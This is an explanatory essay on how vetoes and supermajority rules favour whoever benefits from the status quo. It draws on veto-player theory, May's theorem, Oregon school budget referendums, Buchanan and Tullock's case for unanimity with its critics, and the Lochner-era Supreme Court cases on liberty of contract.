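# Vetoes, inaction and who benefits from the status quo

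## What a veto blocks and what it leaves alone

A veto is the power to stop a decision that others are ready to make. In the United States, a new federal law needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to overrule the president. In Greece, a new law needs only parliament's approval. Defenders of the veto have long valued it as a way to stop bad laws. Alexander Hamilton, who argued for the president's veto in the *Federalist* essays of the 1780s, conceded that it could also stop good laws, but he thought preventing bad ones was worth that loss.

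A veto can stop a change, but it cannot stop things from staying as they are. Someone who wants to end a bad law, or a harm that no law forbids, has to win over every veto holder, while someone content with the situation needs only one of them to refuse. Adding vetoes therefore tends to protect whoever benefits from the existing arrangement, whether it is just, unjust or an accident.

### The terms

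In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a *veto player* as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. A *veto point* is a stage in the procedure at which someone can stop a proposal, such as a committee hearing, a floor vote or a signature. The number of veto points can differ from the number of veto players. If a single disciplined party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, a bill would still have to pass three veto points, but it would face only one veto player under the counting rules in Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000).

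Four other terms are easy to confuse. Suppose a mill empties its waste into a river under a permanent permit. The *status quo* is the rules in force, and the results they produce, when somebody makes a proposal. In this case it is the permit and the dirty water. (The results can change while the rule stays the same, which political scientists call drift.) The *legal default* is what the law permits, forbids or pays for if nobody takes a new decision, so the mill may carry on. The *reversion point* is the outcome that takes effect if a proposal fails. If the permit instead ran out in December unless the town council renewed it, the reversion point would be an idle mill and a clean river, the opposite of the present state. The *baseline* is the state of affairs against which people judge something to be a change, a harm or a benefit. A ban takes something from the owner if the baseline is the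 working mill, but returns something to the people downstream if the baseline is the clean river.

### Three players on a line

Suppose a policy, such as a tax rate or the strictness of a safety rule, sits on a scale from 0 to 10. Three players have a say in it. Their favourite points are 3, 5 and 8, and each prefers policies closer to their own.

Suppose policy stands at 7 and any change needs the agreement of all three players. The players at 3 and 5 want it lower, but the player at 8 refuses every reduction. The other two refuse every increase, so policy stays at 7. The same deadlock holds at any point from 3 to 8, because every move from there takes policy farther from at least one player's preferred point. This range of existing policies that no proposal can replace is called the *gridlock interval*.

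Policy can move when the status quo lies outside the interval. If it is at 1, all three players want an increase, but the player at 3 will accept nothing beyond 5, because 5 is as far from 3 as 1 is. Any deal must therefore land between 1 and 5, and where it lands depends on who makes the offer. If the player at 8 can make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the result is 5 or just below it; if the player at 3 can, the result is 3.

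Under majority rule, however, policy would move from 7 to 5, because two of the three players prefer 5 to 7 and no other point can win a majority against 5. If the group switches from majority rule to unanimity while policy happens to be at 7, the player at 8 gains, because policy stays one step from its preferred point instead of moving three steps away. The players at 3 and 5 each end up two steps further from their preferred points than they would have been under majority rule. If policy had been at 3 at the time of the switch, the player at 3 would have gained instead.

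| Policy when the vetoes arrive | Where it can go if all must agree | Where majority rule would take it | Who gains from the vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 1 and 5 | 5 | the player at 3, unless the deal lands on 5 |
| 3 | nowhere | 5 | the player at 3 |
| 5 | nowhere | 5 | nobody |
| 7 | nowhere | 5 | the player at 8 |
| 9 | between 7 and 9 | 5 | the player at 8 |

Removing the veto of the player at 5 would still leave everything from 3 to 8 frozen, because the two outer players set the ends of that range. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Adding a fourth veto player at 6 would change nothing either, but adding one at 10 would extend the frozen range to 10. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a system is to change. Tsebelis's 1995 article lists three things that reduce the room for change: the number of veto players, the distance between their positions,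 and the internal unity of each one. Unity reduces it because a proposer has only one position to satisfy in a united chamber, rather than a choice of several possible majorities.

None of this favours small government or large, left or right. Other scholars had argued that divided governments cause deficits, but in *Veto Players* (2002) Tsebelis argued that many veto players keep deficits at whatever level a country is used to, such as high in Italy and low in Switzerland. He declined to call stability good or bad, and remarked that people who like the status quo will like institutions that preserve it, a tautology he said he had often seen colleagues overlook.

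### What majority rule treats equally

A theorem from 1952 makes the tilt precise. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, by the mathematician Kenneth May, proves that simple majority rule is the only voting rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give an answer, even if the answer is a tie. It must be anonymous, so that it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. It must be neutral, so that swapping the labels on the two options swaps the result. And it must respond to voters, so that if the options are tied and one voter moves towards the first, the first wins.

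Supermajority rules are not neutral, because they favor whichever option is already law. Suppose a new law needs the support of two-thirds of 100 voters, and sixty prefer option A while forty prefer option B. Whichever option is already law survives, even though the voters' preferences are the same in both cases. A unanimity rule favors existing law even more strongly.

A supermajority rule favours the status quo, but it can still be anonymous, giving every voter one vote of equal weight and favouring no particular person. People benefit from the rule's bias only if they happen to prefer the status quo. This may be why supermajority rules so often seem impartial.

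May's result covers only two options, but *May's theorem in one dimension* extends a version of it to choices along a line. The extension applies when the number of voters is odd and each voter has one favourite point, likes policies less the farther they lie from it on either side, and is never indifferent between two policies. Under those conditions, majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous and neutral, respects unanimous preferences and ranks the options consistently. Neither theorem proves that a rule ought to be neutral. There are serious moral arguments for requiring everyone's consent, and a group may have good reason to make some changes hard. But the theorems do establish that a group that adopts a supermajority rule has chosen to favour something, whether or not its members noticed.

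### When "no" does not mean "stay as we are": Oregon's school budgets

In the cases so far, a failed proposal has left policy unchanged, as usually happens. Tsebelis noted that his theory strictly concerns the default outcome, and that he wrote "status quo" because the two are mostly the same. When the default outcome differs from the status quo, a veto can lose much of its power.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Suppose a school superintendent wants the largest budget the voters will pass and alone decides what goes on the ballot. The voters can only accept the proposal or reject it and live with a fallback fixed by law. If the pivotal voter's ideal budget is 5 on the same ten-point scale, she will accept anything up to 6 when the fallback is 4. When the fallback is 0, she will accept anything up to 10,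 because a budget of 10 is no worse to her than closed schools. She has the same veto in both cases, but using it leaves her worse off when the fallback is 0. She would be better off if the superintendent could levy a moderate tax without asking her.

Oregon offered a way to test this. Each school district could spend up to a set limit without a vote but needed a referendum to spend more. In simplified terms, the limit was a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, growing by 6 percent a year. Bases varied widely, and many were zero, for reasons unrelated to the superintendents of the 1970s.

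Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget elections in 1971. They modelled the proposed budget and the vote together, allowing for family income, the tax cost to a household and the number of children in it. They estimated that a district could not run its schools at all on a fallback budget below about $211 per student. The average proposal was $957 per student, and districts just below that $211 threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 25 percent, but the difference is probably not zero.

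The repeat votes fit the same explanation. Sixty-nine districts passed their budget on the first vote, and the other 42 had all passed one by the fourth. After the first defeat, 16 of those 42 proposed the same amount again and three proposed more. The threat was real, since failed votes had closed schools for months in some districts. Voters also acted as if they didn't know about the state aid their district received, which made the fallback look worse to them than it was. Ladha and colleagues calculated that if voters had been fully aware of the aid, they would have seen the fallback as above the danger line in nearly every district.

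Oregon then changed the fallback, which gives a second test. In May 1987 voters approved a "safety net" that let a district that lost its referendum keep levying roughly what it had before; Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures* records the limit as the last amount voters had approved. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) counted 19 districts that fell back on it after defeats in August and 18 more after the September elections. By 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for money every year (Education Week, 1989). Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal later found in *The twilight of the setter?* (2017) that the safety net had sharply limited the use of a low fallback as a threat to win approval for large budgets.

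It is less clear how far this applies outside Oregon. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined 544 school districts in New York for 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Superintendents in small districts may be less willing to make threats because they meet voters in daily life, but this is a guess.

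A *sunset clause* makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Reformers in the 1970s hoped that such clauses would clear away outdated programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal inferred that they could have the opposite effect on a programme that most legislators would hate to lose. The agency can propose a generous budget, which legislators could accept because the alternative is no programme at all.

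### Vetoes that change what people propose

In the line example, the proposals are fixed and vetoes determine which of them survive. Several writers have objected that vetoes also affect what people propose.

Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, drops the assumption that players ignore the future. His model has two periods. A party in power can pass a law in the first, and its opponents can repeal it in the second if they control every body whose consent they need. For example, a law might be worth 10 to its supporters and take 6 in time and political capital to pass, and they might lose more than 4 by softening it enough to survive a hostile government. Each party has an even chance of winning any given chamber. With one chamber, the odds of repeal are one in two, so the law is worth 5 on average and nobody will put in the 6 needed to pass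 it. With a second, independently elected chamber, the opponents need both to repeal the law, and they win both one time in four. The law is then worth 7.5 on average, so a party that controls both chambers will pass it without concessions. The chance that the law passes and survives rises from zero to about 19 percent. Adding a third body on the same terms lowers that chance to about 11 percent, because one party so rarely holds all three.

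More vetoes can therefore lead to more laws, and harsher ones. Stephenson notes that his model leaves out laws that need regular renewal and suits cases where later effects matter more than immediate ones. His result counts heavily against the idea that divided power guarantees moderation, but much less against the claim that vetoes protect whatever is in place, since the harsh law is worth passing only because the vetoes will protect it afterwards.

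Two essays challenge the common view that adding a veto player leaves fewer laws because it rejects some of those a legislature passes. Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* argues that a second chamber also writes bills, so the total may rise. Its evidence comes from the four American states that have switched between one chamber and two. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont passed more laws on average with two chambers, though the rise in Georgia was not statistically significant. Nebraska passed more with one. The essay calls the data illustrative at best, and four cases spread over 150 years could hardly support a stronger claim. The number of laws passed also doesn't show whether policy moved. If both chambers must agree, a policy inside the gridlock interval stays put no matter which of them drafts the bill.

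The companion essay, Law & Liberty's *How Separation-of-Power Systems Can Disrupt, Rather than Preserve, the Status Quo*, considers bodies that can only block, such as courts with the power to strike down statutes. It drops the assumption that legislators would pass the same bills with or without a court to review them. Legislators who expect judges to catch their mistakes may pass more laws, and worse ones. The essay compares this to car insurance, which leads people to drive more miles and take less care. More or fewer laws may survive as a result, depending on how many the judges strike down.

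*Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts 2025) changes a more basic assumption. In its model, a proposal has both a position on the line and a quality that every player values, such as lower cost or competent administration. Quality takes work, which whoever drafts the proposal must do up front, but it lets them win the consent of players who dislike the proposal's position. A player's loss is the square of the distance from their favourite point, and quality offsets it unit for unit. With the policy stuck at 7, the player at 8 loses 1. That player would lose 9 at 5, so a proposal there would pass with 8 units of quality. A proposal at 6 would need only 3.

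Whether anyone drafts new proposals depends on how extreme the veto players are. When they are moderate, people on both sides draft proposals, though the vetoes dampen the competition somewhat. When they are very extreme, their consent is too hard to win, so drafting stops and gridlock follows. In between, Hirsch and Shotts find a range in which a centrist decision-maker is better off with the vetoes than without them, because the side that dislikes the status quo works hard on a proposal good enough to win its opponents over. This is a point in favour of vetoes, but the effort falls on that side, since the side that the status quo favours can often do nothing.

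### Four questions for any veto

These models differ on how much gets done under many vetoes. None of them contradicts the observation that a veto's effect depends on what it protects, which has to be looked up case by case. Four questions cover most of what needs checking, and Oregon in 1971 shows how they apply.

1. *Who set the default?* In Oregon it was the state's constitution, through a formula that reached back to 1916. Neither the superintendents nor the voters of 1971 had chosen it.
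2. *Who can block a change to it?* A majority of a district's voters could refuse any budget above the free amount. They could not offer a budget of their own.
3. *Does it age?* At 6 percent a year, a base of $10 in 1916 had become almost $250 by 1971. A base of zero was still zero, and the cost of running a school was not.
4. *Who gains from it now, compared with when the veto was installed?* A low limit on what a district may spend without asking looks like a protection for taxpayers. By 1971 the lowest limits were helping superintendents to win larger budgets.

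## Does requiring everyone's consent treat both sides equally?

If a group can act only when every member agrees, no majority can make anyone pay for something they don't want. This is the basis of the classic argument for vetoes, which the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made in an 1896 essay later translated as *A New Principle of Just Taxation*.

Suppose five households vote on a street lamp that costs 100, and each would pay 20. Three of them value the lamp at 25 and the other two don't value it at all. A majority will buy the lamp, although it is worth only 75 to the five households combined. If everyone must agree, the two households refuse and the lamp isn't bought. Suppose instead that the three households value the lamp at 40 each, or 120 in total. They can offer to pay the whole bill and still gain, and the other two have no reason to object. Wicksell therefore wanted parliament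 to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to try several ways of dividing the cost. If no division came close to unanimous support, the service was probably not worth its price. He settled for near-unanimity because one stubborn member could otherwise block everyone else.

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this principle into a theory of constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) describes unanimity as the political counterpart of a market exchange, which goes ahead only if both parties want it. Under any weaker rule, some people bear the burden of decisions they opposed. Buchanan and Tullock saw a tax on an unwilling minority as an imposed cost in the same sense as soot from a neighbour's chimney.

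The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of later votes they will be on. *External costs* are what this person expects to lose through other people's decisions. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply near unanimity. Under unanimity, each person can demand the whole gain in return for consent because nobody can be replaced, whereas under majority rule a coalition can drop a member who asks too much and recruit somebody else.

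The best rule has the lowest total of external and decision costs. Suppose the person expects external costs of 40 under a bare majority, 20 under a two-thirds rule, 8 under a five-sixths rule and none under unanimity, with decision costs of 5, 12, 30 and 200. The two-thirds rule is best, with a total of 32. The best rule also depends on the subject. For changes to property rights, where one vote could ruin someone, Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on something close to unanimity. For schools or fire safety, they expected people to accept much less. As The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) points out, Buchanan did not want unanimity for day-to-day decisions. But he and Tullock treated it as the ideal and majority rule as a practical expedient.

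### A factory and its neighbours

Unanimity eliminates only the external costs that collective action imposes. A veto over a group's decisions protects a person from the group's taxes and regulations, but not from a neighbour who acts without asking the group. Buchanan and Tullock recognised that complete protection would require unanimity for "all decisions, public and private".

*Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015), an essay on the online forum Liberty Matters, concludes that Buchanan's theory depends on every act being forbidden until everyone permits it. The essay contrasts this with a view it links to the economist Ronald Coase and the philosopher Anthony de Jasay, in which every act is allowed at first and people bargain over the effects. Real legal systems permit some harmful acts and forbid others, so a unanimity rule starts from a mixture of the two.

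Suppose a factory's smoke does damage worth 10 to each of ten households, or 100 in all, and the law on smoke can change only if the factory and every household agree. If the law currently allows smoke, this requirement favours the factory, because the households need its consent to stop the smoke. If the law currently forbids smoke, the same requirement favours the households, because the factory needs consent from all of them to start.

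Buchanan and Tullock answered that people can pay each other to agree. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their book, they propose taxing the owners of the damaged property and using the money to compensate the factory for installing smoke-abatement equipment. If the equipment costs less than the damage, some deal leaves everyone better off. The table shows the results if bargaining is free and the factory earns enough to keep running in every case.

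| Legal default | Equipment costs 60 | Equipment costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke allowed | Clean air; the neighbours pay the factory between 60 and 100 | Smoke; the neighbours bear damage of 100 |
| Smoke forbidden | Clean air; the factory pays 60 for the equipment | Smoke; the factory pays the neighbours between 100 and 150 |

Side payments let the parties avoid a wasteful default, so the air is clean whenever cleaning it costs less than the smoke does. But the default still determines who pays. If the equipment costs 60 and the law allows smoke, the neighbours must pay the factory at least 60 to stop, and the factory may make a profit of up to 40.

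Free bargaining also weakens the case for unanimity over other voting rules. In *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, Buchanan and Tullock accept that with full side payments any voting rule leads to a position where nobody can gain without someone else losing. They still prefer unanimity because it ensures that nobody loses along the way, though "losing" here means ending up worse off than wherever the parties began.

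In practice, bargaining is difficult, so the default can also decide whether the smoke stops. If the law allows smoke, each household may refuse to contribute and hope that the others will pay. If the law forbids it, any household can hold out for far more than its damage. The outcome can also depend on how much money the households have. If each of the ten can spare only 5, they can raise only 50, which is not enough for equipment that costs 60. Yet if the law forbade smoke, the same households could turn down an offer of 9 each to put up with it.

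Buchanan and Tullock wrote that a harm was "only apparent and not real" if no compensation scheme could win everyone's agreement, even if organising one cost nothing. By that test, smoke does no real harm to people who are too poor to pay for its removal. The political scientist Douglas Rae quoted this passage in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) and called it analytically incorrect.

### Five passengers in a railway compartment

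When a factory was already operating before anyone proposed a change, letting it continue can look like the natural default. In *Political Argument* (1965), the British philosopher Brian Barry gave an example that avoids this problem. Five passengers share a railway compartment that has no sign permitting or forbidding smoking. Some want to smoke and others object.

If five passengers in a compartment may smoke only when all of them consent, one objector can prevent it, but if they may smoke unless all five agree to a ban, one smoker can smoke against the wishes of the other four. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't determine which of these rules to use, so somebody has to choose one first. A majority vote avoids this problem because it satisfies May's neutrality condition. However, it lets three smokers outvote a passenger with asthma, which is the kind of harm that Buchanan and Tullock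 feared.

Later mathematical work also found that the case for majority rule over unanimity depends on neutrality. In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1998) looked for the voting rule that meets a list of reasonable conditions across the widest range of possible preferences. They found that this rule is majority rule when the list includes neutrality, but unanimity when they replace neutrality with the weaker condition that a group's choice between two options should not depend on how people rank a third.

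In his article, Rae used the problem to make a general argument against consent as a standard for government. On his account, the law can require an act, forbid it or permit it, and every law is some combination of these. Keeping the law as it is therefore also means choosing a rule, and if people disagree, that rule binds someone who did not consent to it. He concluded that universal consent is logically impossible. A veto can guarantee only that nobody suffers a *new* rule against their will.

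Rae also noticed that theories of consent differ about what happens when agreement fails. Wicksell required consent to continue spending as well as to increase it, so without agreement there would be no spending at all. Rae's notes mention Earl Landgrebe, an Indiana congressman who claimed to have voted against every non-military appropriation in the 1971–72 Congress. Under strict unanimity, Landgrebe alone could have shut down the civilian government. John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician and defender of slavery, wanted each major interest in society to have a veto. Rae read him as extending that veto to policies already in force, such as the federal tariff that South Carolina opposed. Such a veto seems more even-handed than one over new laws only, but using it leaves no law in place, and in the smoke dispute the factory wins if there is no law.

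In another note, Rae observed that a strict consent rule would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child. Tullock's *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975) cited work by the economists Harold Hochman and James Rodgers on redistribution that everyone could accept. People who care about the poor may agree to a tax that helps them, provided that others pay it too. Tullock added that most redistribution in modern welfare states moved money between members of the middle class, and relatively little went from rich to poor. If he was right, majority rule would be an unreliable way to help the poor. Rae conceded that other voting rules shared many of the faults he had found in consent. But even if Tullock was right, the rich would still decide how far redistribution could go under a consent rule.

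### Nowhere else to start

Buchanan defended using the status quo as a starting point in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), without claiming that it was just. He argued that reformers have nowhere else to start, and that nobody has the authority to impose a private idea of justice on people who reject it. On this view, agreement among those affected is the only evidence that a change is an improvement. The economist Peter Boettke explains in Liberty Matters (2013) that this makes each reform a hypothesis, which fails if people will not agree to it. Reformers who want to end a privilege must therefore be ready to compensate its holders. Buchanan thought the holders might also give up something without compensation if they feared that the whole arrangement would otherwise collapse.

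Every reform starts from the present, whether it is decided by majority rule or by unanimity, so that fact cannot settle who should be able to refuse a change. A refusal also reveals little about the reform. Someone who profits from an injustice will vote against ending it for the same reason that a victim would vote against creating it, and both proposals would fail a unanimity test.

Compensation can break the deadlock, but it raises a moral problem. When Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The payment made the law easier to pass, but Parliament used the slaveholders' existing position as the baseline for measuring loss.

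Some of Buchanan's critics shared his suspicion of government. A Mises Institute essay quotes the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who complained that the unanimity rule seemed libertarian but propped up the status quo, whatever it happened to be. Long before, Wicksell had written that just taxation presupposes a just distribution of property and income, and that it would be asking too much to require property holders' consent to correct an unjust one. Buchanan's worry about who decides what counts as unjust is still a good reason to make some changes hard, but it does not make the existing distribution more legitimate than the alternatives.

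### When a veto catches mistakes

Another defence of vetoes is that people make mistakes. In *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty*, Gratton and Morelli (2020) model one politician who proposes reforms and another who can block them. Both want voters to think they are competent. Competent proposers design good reforms, while incompetent ones design bad reforms and propose them anyway because doing nothing would reveal their incompetence. A competent veto holder can tell good reforms from bad ones, but an incompetent one has to guess.

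Suppose half of all politicians are competent, and voters have an even chance of seeing a reform's results before the next election. Without a veto, the chance of a good reform and the chance of a bad one are both 50 percent. In Gratton and Morelli's equations, adding a veto cuts the chance of a bad reform to about 10 percent and the chance of a good one to about 35 percent. The veto is worth having unless the benefit of a good reform is more than about 2.7 times the harm of a bad one.

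Better-informed voters can make the veto less useful. If voters' chance of seeing the results rises to 90 percent, the chance of a good reform falls to about 32 percent. An incompetent veto holder becomes more cautious, because voters may discover that an enacted reform was bad but never see what a blocked one would have done. Gratton and Morelli therefore find a stronger case for vetoes where results take years to appear, as with plans for a future pandemic, and a weaker one in a crisis, when inaction can do more harm than a wrong decision. They also warn that unelected veto holders may fear bad reforms more than the public does, and that an incompetent one will block everything if that fear is strong enough.

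These results concern mistakes rather than conflicts of interest. The model has a single voter, who always values an unchanged policy at zero, so nobody in it benefits from the lack of reform the way the factory does when the law allows smoke.

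## Lochner to West Coast Hotel: courts that treated the market as neutral

As in the smoke dispute, the law already favours one side before an employer and a worker start to bargain. Even where no statute mentions hours or pay, the law determines who owns the workplace, who may enter it and which promises a court will enforce. Between 1905 and 1937 the US Supreme Court repeatedly decided whether a legislature could change the terms of employment. In several famous cases the majority treated the unregulated bargain as a neutral starting point and required a special reason for changing it.

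### A veto that comes after the law

*Judicial review* is the power of a court to refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution. It adds a final veto point after a statute has passed, though judges can act only when somebody brings a case. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices are enough to block a statute, and then only a constitutional amendment or a change of mind by the Court can restore it. For the statute's supporters, this has the same effect as a veto, but the justices did not see it as one. In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), the majority denied having any power "to review and nullify acts of Congress" and said that a court merely applies the higher of two conflicting laws.

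A president's veto leaves existing law in place, but a court can remove a statute that has been in force for years and bring back older rules. Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* traces New York's limit on bakers' hours to the state's Bakeshop Act of 1895, so the limit was ten years old when the Court struck it down. By then the ten-hour limit was the status quo in New York, and the Court was protecting an older baseline, the common law. Those rules, which judges had built up through earlier decisions, let employers and workers agree to almost any hours and any wage.

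These rulings rested on the doctrine of *liberty of contract*. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fifth Amendment places the same restriction on Congress. The Court read "liberty" to include the right to make contracts, including contracts to work. States could still limit that right under their *police power*, the authority to protect safety, health, morals and the general welfare. A law that restricted contracts survived if the judges thought it served one of those purposes, so the outcome depended heavily on what they counted as the general welfare.

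### Ten hours a day in a Utica bakery

New York's limit on bakers' hours began with a union campaign for a ten-hour day and a sixty-hour week. The legal historian David Bernstein describes the bakers' reasons in *Lochner v. New York: A Centennial Retrospective* (2005). Employers usually paid by the day, so bakers hoped to earn the same money for less work. They also expected shorter hours to spread the available jobs among more people, and they blamed flour dust and fumes for lung disease. The legislature put the limit into a law that also regulated bakeries' drainage, ventilation and ceiling heights.

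Joseph Lochner ran a bakery in Utica. A county court fined him $50 for his second offence of letting an employee work more than sixty hours in a week. Two state appeal courts upheld the conviction, by three votes to two and then by four to three. The Supreme Court reversed it by five to four in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), although eleven of the twenty-one judges across the three courts had voted for the law.

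Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for the majority, briefly dismissed the case for the law as a "labor law, pure and simple". He reasoned that bakers were as intelligent as other workers and could look after themselves, so the public had no interest in how long they worked. He thought the law also went too far as a health law. Nearly every job affects health a little, he argued, and a legislature that could limit bakers' hours for this reason could do the same for bank clerks in buildings that get no sun. He suspected that New York's legislators had really wanted to regulate the bargain between bakers and their employers. He did not object to the rules on plumbing and ventilation.

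Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by two others, accepted that liberty of contract existed but would have upheld any law that did not plainly exceed the state's powers. He quoted medical writers on the effects of flour dust, heat and night work, and added that legislators might have believed that bakers and their employers "were not upon an equal footing". Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented alone. In his *Dissent in Lochner v. New York* (1905), he objected that the majority had decided the case on "an economic theory which a large part of the country does not entertain".

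The ruling helped employers who wanted long shifts, but others also stood to lose from the limit. An essay in Law & Liberty's *Rehabilitating Lochner* symposium points out that it threatened small non-union bakeries, which immigrants often ran or worked in, and that the union knew this. Interests could also change. Henry Weismann, a union leader who had fought for the law, later became an employer and helped represent Lochner against it, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's casebook introduction to *Lochner*.

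### Inequality as the result of freedom

In 1911 a railway superintendent in Kansas, T. B. Coppage, asked a switchman named Hedges to sign a promise to leave his union. Hedges would have lost insurance benefits worth $1,500 by leaving. He refused to sign, and Coppage dismissed him. A 1903 Kansas law made it a crime to demand such a promise, and the state's courts convicted Coppage. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Coppage v. Kansas* (1915).

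Justice Mahlon Pitney reasoned that Hedges and the railway had the same right to end his employment for any reason. If the railway could dismiss a man for belonging to a union, it could also tell him so in advance and let him choose. The Kansas court had observed that workers can seldom afford to be as independent as employers. Pitney agreed, but he thought such inequality was present in every contract. Wherever private property exists, he wrote, "there must and will be inequalities of fortune". He considered these inequalities legitimate because they came from people using their rights, so a state could not set out to remove them "without other object in view".

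In this argument, Pitney took for granted what each side owned when the bargaining began. He attributed the inequality between them to the existing distribution of property, then counted a law that reduced that inequality as interference. Both had an equal right to walk away, but the railway could do so far more easily.

### Who should pay for a worker's needs

The next case concerned a 1918 act of Congress that set up a board to fix minimum wages for women in the District of Columbia. The board's lawyers told the Court that nobody in the House had opposed the bill and only twelve senators had voted against it. The board set the minimum at $16.50 a week for women who served food or worked in shops, and $15 for women in laundries. A hospital and a woman who operated a hotel lift challenged the law. The minimum had ended a job that she and her employer both wanted her to keep, which shows why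 some workers opposed such laws.

In *Adkins*, the Court struck the law down by five votes to three. Justice George Sutherland conceded that freedom of contract is not absolute, but wrote that this freedom was "the general rule and restraint the exception". Legislators therefore needed exceptional circumstances to justify setting a minimum wage, but did not have to justify leaving wages alone.

Sutherland also considered who should pay when a worker's wage did not cover her needs. He called a minimum wage above the value of her work a "compulsory exaction from the employer for the support of a partially indigent person". He reasoned that the employer had not caused her poverty and that any wage reduced it. She had no more claim on her employer for the difference than a shopper has on a grocer for food she needs but cannot afford. If the burden belonged to anybody, he wrote, it belonged to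 "society as a whole".

Felix Frankfurter, who argued the board's case and later became a justice, had told the Court the opposite. When a wage is below the cost of living, he said, either someone else makes up the difference or the worker's health suffers. He argued that the employer, who benefits from her work, should pay what it costs to sustain her and had no constitutional right to "such an indirect subsidy". The majority rejected this argument in 1923.

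Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former Republican president, dissented. The Court had already allowed some limits on working hours, and he saw no difference in principle between hours and wages, since a worker's pay is one multiplied by the other. He admitted that a minimum wage might leave some oppressed workers worse off, but he did not think judges should strike down a law because they considered its economics unsound.

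The Court then applied *Adkins* to the states, striking down minimum wage laws for women in Arizona in 1925 and Arkansas in 1927. In 1936 it rejected New York's law in *Morehead v. New York ex rel. Tipaldo*. According to the official summary of that decision, *Adkins* meant that a state could not change an adult woman's agreed pay "by any form of legislation".

### Elsie Parrish's missing wages

Elsie Parrish worked as a hotel chambermaid in Washington state, which had passed a minimum wage law for women in 1913. The minimum for her job was $14.50 for a 48-hour week. She was paid less and sued for the difference. The hotel relied on *Adkins*. Her lawyers argued that her case was different because hotels serve the public in a special way, but the Court called this "obviously futile", since one of the women in *Adkins* had also worked in a hotel. Parrish could win only if the Court overruled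 *Adkins*.

The Supreme Court upheld a state minimum wage for women, by five votes to four, in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution protects liberty but never mentions freedom of contract, and that liberty in an organised society needs the protection of law against threats to health, safety and welfare. A reasonable regulation in the community's interest was therefore due process. He quoted *Holden v. Hardy*, the 1898 decision upholding an eight-hour day for miners, in which the Court had recognised that mine owners lay down the rules and their workers have little choice but to obey. If a state could protect workers' health by limiting their hours, Hughes saw no reason why it could not do so by setting a minimum wage. He noted that women were among the lowest-paid workers and had little bargaining power. Even if the policy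 was debatable, he wrote, "the Legislature is entitled to its judgment".

Hughes then added what he called a further and compelling consideration. The Depression had shown that people who cannot live on their wages turn to public relief. "What these workers lose in wages the taxpayers are called upon to pay", he wrote, and the community need not provide "what is in effect a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

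That sentence reverses the baseline in *Adkins*. Suppose a chambermaid needs $14.50 a week to live, the hotel pays her $12, and public relief supplies the other $2.50.

| Baseline | What happens at a wage of $12 | What a minimum of $14.50 does |
|---|---|---|
| The wage the two sides agreed | The hotel pays what it owes | Takes $2.50 from the hotel to support a poor worker |
| The worker's cost of living | Taxpayers cover $2.50 of the hotel's labour cost | Ends the taxpayers' payment to the hotel |

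The wages, the need and the relief payment are the same in both rows. Sutherland and Hughes agreed that someone would have to meet the need. They disagreed about who was responsible for meeting it before the legislature acted, and so about whether the minimum wage imposed a new burden on the employer or returned one that was already the employer's.

Hughes's baseline needs a defence as much as Sutherland's does. If the hotel would respond to the law by raising her pay from $12 to $14.50, the law saves taxpayers $2.50. But if it would dismiss her instead, relief would have to provide the full $14.50, which would cost taxpayers $12 more than before. Hughes repeated Taft's point that legislators may presume most employers will stay in business and accept lower profits. He had little evidence for this, and he acknowledged that nobody had filed a factual brief in the case. The subsidy argument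 shows that low pay can cost other people money, but how much depends on what employers do when the minimum rises.

### Sunstein's account of the error

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a general theory on this reversal in a 1987 article, *Lochner's Legacy*. Sunstein thought the usual complaint about the *Lochner* Court, that its judges had overruled elected legislatures, missed the main problem.

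On his account, the Court wanted government to be neutral, so a law had to serve the public rather than take from one group to benefit another. Judges used the distribution of wealth and rights under the common law as the baseline for identifying such takings. They regarded leaving that distribution alone as inaction and changing it as a partisan act that required a reason. Sunstein later called this *status-quo neutrality*.

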